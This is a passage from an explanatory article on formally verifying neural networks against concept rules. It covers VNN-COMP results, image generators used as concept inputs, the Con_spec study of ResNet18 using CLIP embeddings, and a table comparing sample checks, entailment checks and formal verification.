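The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, of which VGG-16 was still the largest. α,β-CROWN won again among 13 tools. The runner-up was vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A new format for stating properties allows several copies of a network in one problem, so it can express rules that compare two inputs, such as "the larger input gets the larger output". The language of the sample check cannot express such rules. A long-term goal, according to Kaulen and colleagues, is for tools to output each proof in a form that an independent program can check.

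### Writing the rule down

For a network whose inputs already have names, checking a concept rule is an ordinary verification problem. For example, the output of the emotion network that only recognises happiness exceeds 0.9, and so rounds to 1 on the scale of fifths, exactly when the sum going into its last unit exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. The rule "typical happy faces have raised cheeks or smile, at 3/5" then becomes the claim that this sum is at most ln 9 whenever au6 and au12 are at most 0.5 and the other 15 intensities are anywhere between 0 and 1.

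The entailment check found a counterexample to this rule in the rounded network, and a verifier could determine whether the rule also fails in the original network. The network has 75 hidden units, which is tiny by VNN-COMP standards, but the verifier would have to cover the whole input space instead of a small neighbourhood, which makes the problem harder.

Nobody can write "octagonal" as a condition on the pixels of a photograph. The traffic-sign problems in VNN-COMP therefore set no conditions on shape or colour, and require only that the network give a sign the same label when each pixel changes by up to a given amount.

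### Concepts as inputs to an image generator

One way around the problem is to put an image generator, itself a neural network, in front of the network that processes the image. The concept then becomes an input. In one VNN-COMP task, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property is that for all distances in a small range, and all scenes within given limits, the estimate stays in a slightly wider range. The verifier treats the two networks as one, with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 9 of the 21 problems of this kind and refuted it in the other 12.

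Another task uses a generator that slants handwritten digits to check whether a classifier still identifies them correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 65 of these 72 properties and refuted the other 7. A third task involves a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The inputs in this task are the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that represent the surroundings.

These proofs cover every image that the generator can draw from the allowed inputs, but those images may not include the ones a real camera would take. If the generator draws a vehicle at 25 metres when the input is 20, a correct estimate of 25 breaks the property, just as an error in a concept detector can make a network appear to break a rule that it follows. Someone also has to build a generator with an input for each concept in the rule.

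### Con_spec and the ResNet18 study

The alternative is to read the concepts from the network's internal numbers. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues do this with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions.

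Their language for rules, Con_spec, has two kinds of basic statement. One is that the network's top answer for an image x is the class c, written predict(x, c). The other is that one concept is stronger than another in x, as in wheels > ears. "And", "or" and "not" combine these statements. An example is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which means that whenever the network answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. Because the rule compares two concepts, nobody has to choose a threshold for either.

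Each Con_spec rule also has a scope B, and the network satisfies the rule if it holds for every input in B. The scope can be all possible inputs, a region of them, or a set of test images. Checking a rule on a set of test images is a sample check, so the same rule can be used for both formal verification and sample checks.

The network in the study was a ResNet18, an image classifier that was right for 96.7% of its test images. It first turns an image into an embedding w, also of 512 numbers, and a single linear layer then calculates scores for ten classes. To find the direction of a concept such as "metallic", Mangal and colleagues averaged CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". This requires no labelled images. They then fitted a linear map from ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's,

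z = Mw + d,

so that z comes as close as possible to CLIP's own embedding of the same image. On test images the map's R² was 0.786, which means that it reproduced about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and the concept's direction.

In one example from Mangal and colleagues, ResNet18 classifies a photograph of a plane as "ship", while CLIP correctly classifies it as "plane". The translated embedding z also gives "ship", which they cite as evidence that the two embeddings do not match perfectly. For checking ResNet18, this result is partly reassuring, because z reflects how ResNet18 represents the image rather than how CLIP would.

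### Which rules held

The rules came from RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text), and pairing each with the 12 others gives 72 comparisons, such as wheels > wings. The ten classes have 522 comparisons in total.

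Mangal and colleagues first checked the comparisons on a sample, the test images. For trucks, a consistently high share of images satisfied each comparison, except those involving text. Results for other classes were similar, both with CLIP's own embeddings and with the translated ones. They used these results to judge whether the concept directions make sense, assuming that real trucks have wheels and not wings.

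They then tried to prove the rules for whole regions of embeddings. Each region was a box, which gives every one of the 512 numbers in w a lowest and a highest value. For a rule such as predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, a solver looks for a counterexample that meets these conditions:

1. Each number in w lies within its range.
2. The score for "truck" is at least as high as each of the nine other scores.
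3. z = Mw + d.
4. z is more similar to "ears" than to "wheels", by a margin ε that the solver makes as large as possible.

If no such w exists, the rule holds everywhere in the box. A cosine normally requires dividing by the length of z, but that length is on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The conditions are therefore all linear, as is the last layer of the network, so there are no ReLU units to split. Each problem took at most a few seconds. In effect, every comparison is a linear concept detector on ResNet18's embedding, built from captions instead of labelled images.

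The proofs leave out the rest of ResNet18, which turns pixels into embeddings. Mangal and colleagues justify this by proving that checking the last layer on the embeddings of a set of images gives the same result as checking the whole network on those images. A rule that holds throughout a box containing all of these embeddings also holds for each of them, so proving the rule for the box is enough.

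They tried three kinds of box and used only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images. The largest boxes contained the embeddings of all images that the network assigned to a class. Slightly smaller boxes left out the images it misclassified. The smallest boxes grouped images by which units were active, with 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

Over the large boxes for trucks, rectangular > patterned came closest to holding, while wheels > coloured eyes had a high violation. Leaving out the wrongly classified images reduced the violation for every rule, and using the smallest boxes reduced it further. Each small box satisfied a different set of rules. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. All the rules held in two of the small boxes for trucks and one for cars, but each of these boxes contained only one embedding, so each proof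 amounts to checking one input.

### What a box of embeddings contains

A violation in a large box may not correspond to any photograph, because the box lets each number in the embedding vary independently, while in real images the numbers vary together. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the rule is that the first exceeds the second, and three images give (0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.8). All three satisfy the rule, but the smallest box around them also contains (0.2, 0.8), which breaks it by 0.6, and possibly no image produces that embedding. A box over 512 numbers can contain far more such combinations. Mangal and colleagues found that many violations came from noise of this kind, and they describe a precise definition of realistic inputs as an open problem.

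A proof can also fail to cover some real images, because a new photograph's embedding may fall outside the box. If the box comes from n random images of a class, each number in a new image's embedding has a probability of up to 2/(n + 1) of lying outside its range. RIVAL10 has about 2,600 images per class, so a new image would have an average of up to 512 × 2/2,601, or about 0.39, out-of-range numbers among its 512. If the numbers varied independently, up to about a third of new images would have at least one out of range. A program could check each image while the network is in use and report when the proof does not apply.

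The proof is also relative to the concept map. It shows that the translated embedding is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Whether the network has therefore detected wheels depends on CLIP, the captions and the linear map.

Proofs about pixels would avoid the artificial boxes. Someone could attach the concept comparisons to the network as extra outputs and use a tool such as α,β-CROWN to check the rule for all small changes to one photograph. The rule would then have the same form as the properties in VNN-COMP. Such proofs seem feasible for at least some photographs, because one of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks is almost identical to a standard ResNet18, though its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. They could establish that no small change breaks the rule, which the search by Dankworth and Schwalbe cannot do. But each proof would cover only small changes to one image, not all photographs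 of trucks.

### The three checks compared

| | Sample check | Entailment check | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The finite sample Δ | Every combination of rounded input values | Every input in a stated region, often infinitely many |
| Cost | Polynomial in the size of the sample, plus one run of the network per input | Exponential in the worst case; seconds to hours, and some runs gave no result | Exponential in the worst case; seconds if the part to be checked is linear |
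| Scale so far | Any network that people can run | 75 hidden units in a trained network, 400 units in random ones | 138 million parameters for some pixel changes; the last layer of ResNet18 for concept rules |
| Where concepts come from | Named units or concept detectors | Named units | Named inputs and outputs, an image generator or a concept map |
| What a pass means | The rule holds on Δ; if Δ is a random sample, failures are probably rare at its source | The rule holds for every input of the rounded network | The rule holds throughout the region, provided the verifier has no bugs and the concept map or generator is accurate |
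| What a failure means | An input in the sample breaks the rule, or a detector made a mistake | A combination breaks the rule in the rounded network, but perhaps not in the original | An input in the region breaks the rule, but it may not correspond to any real image |
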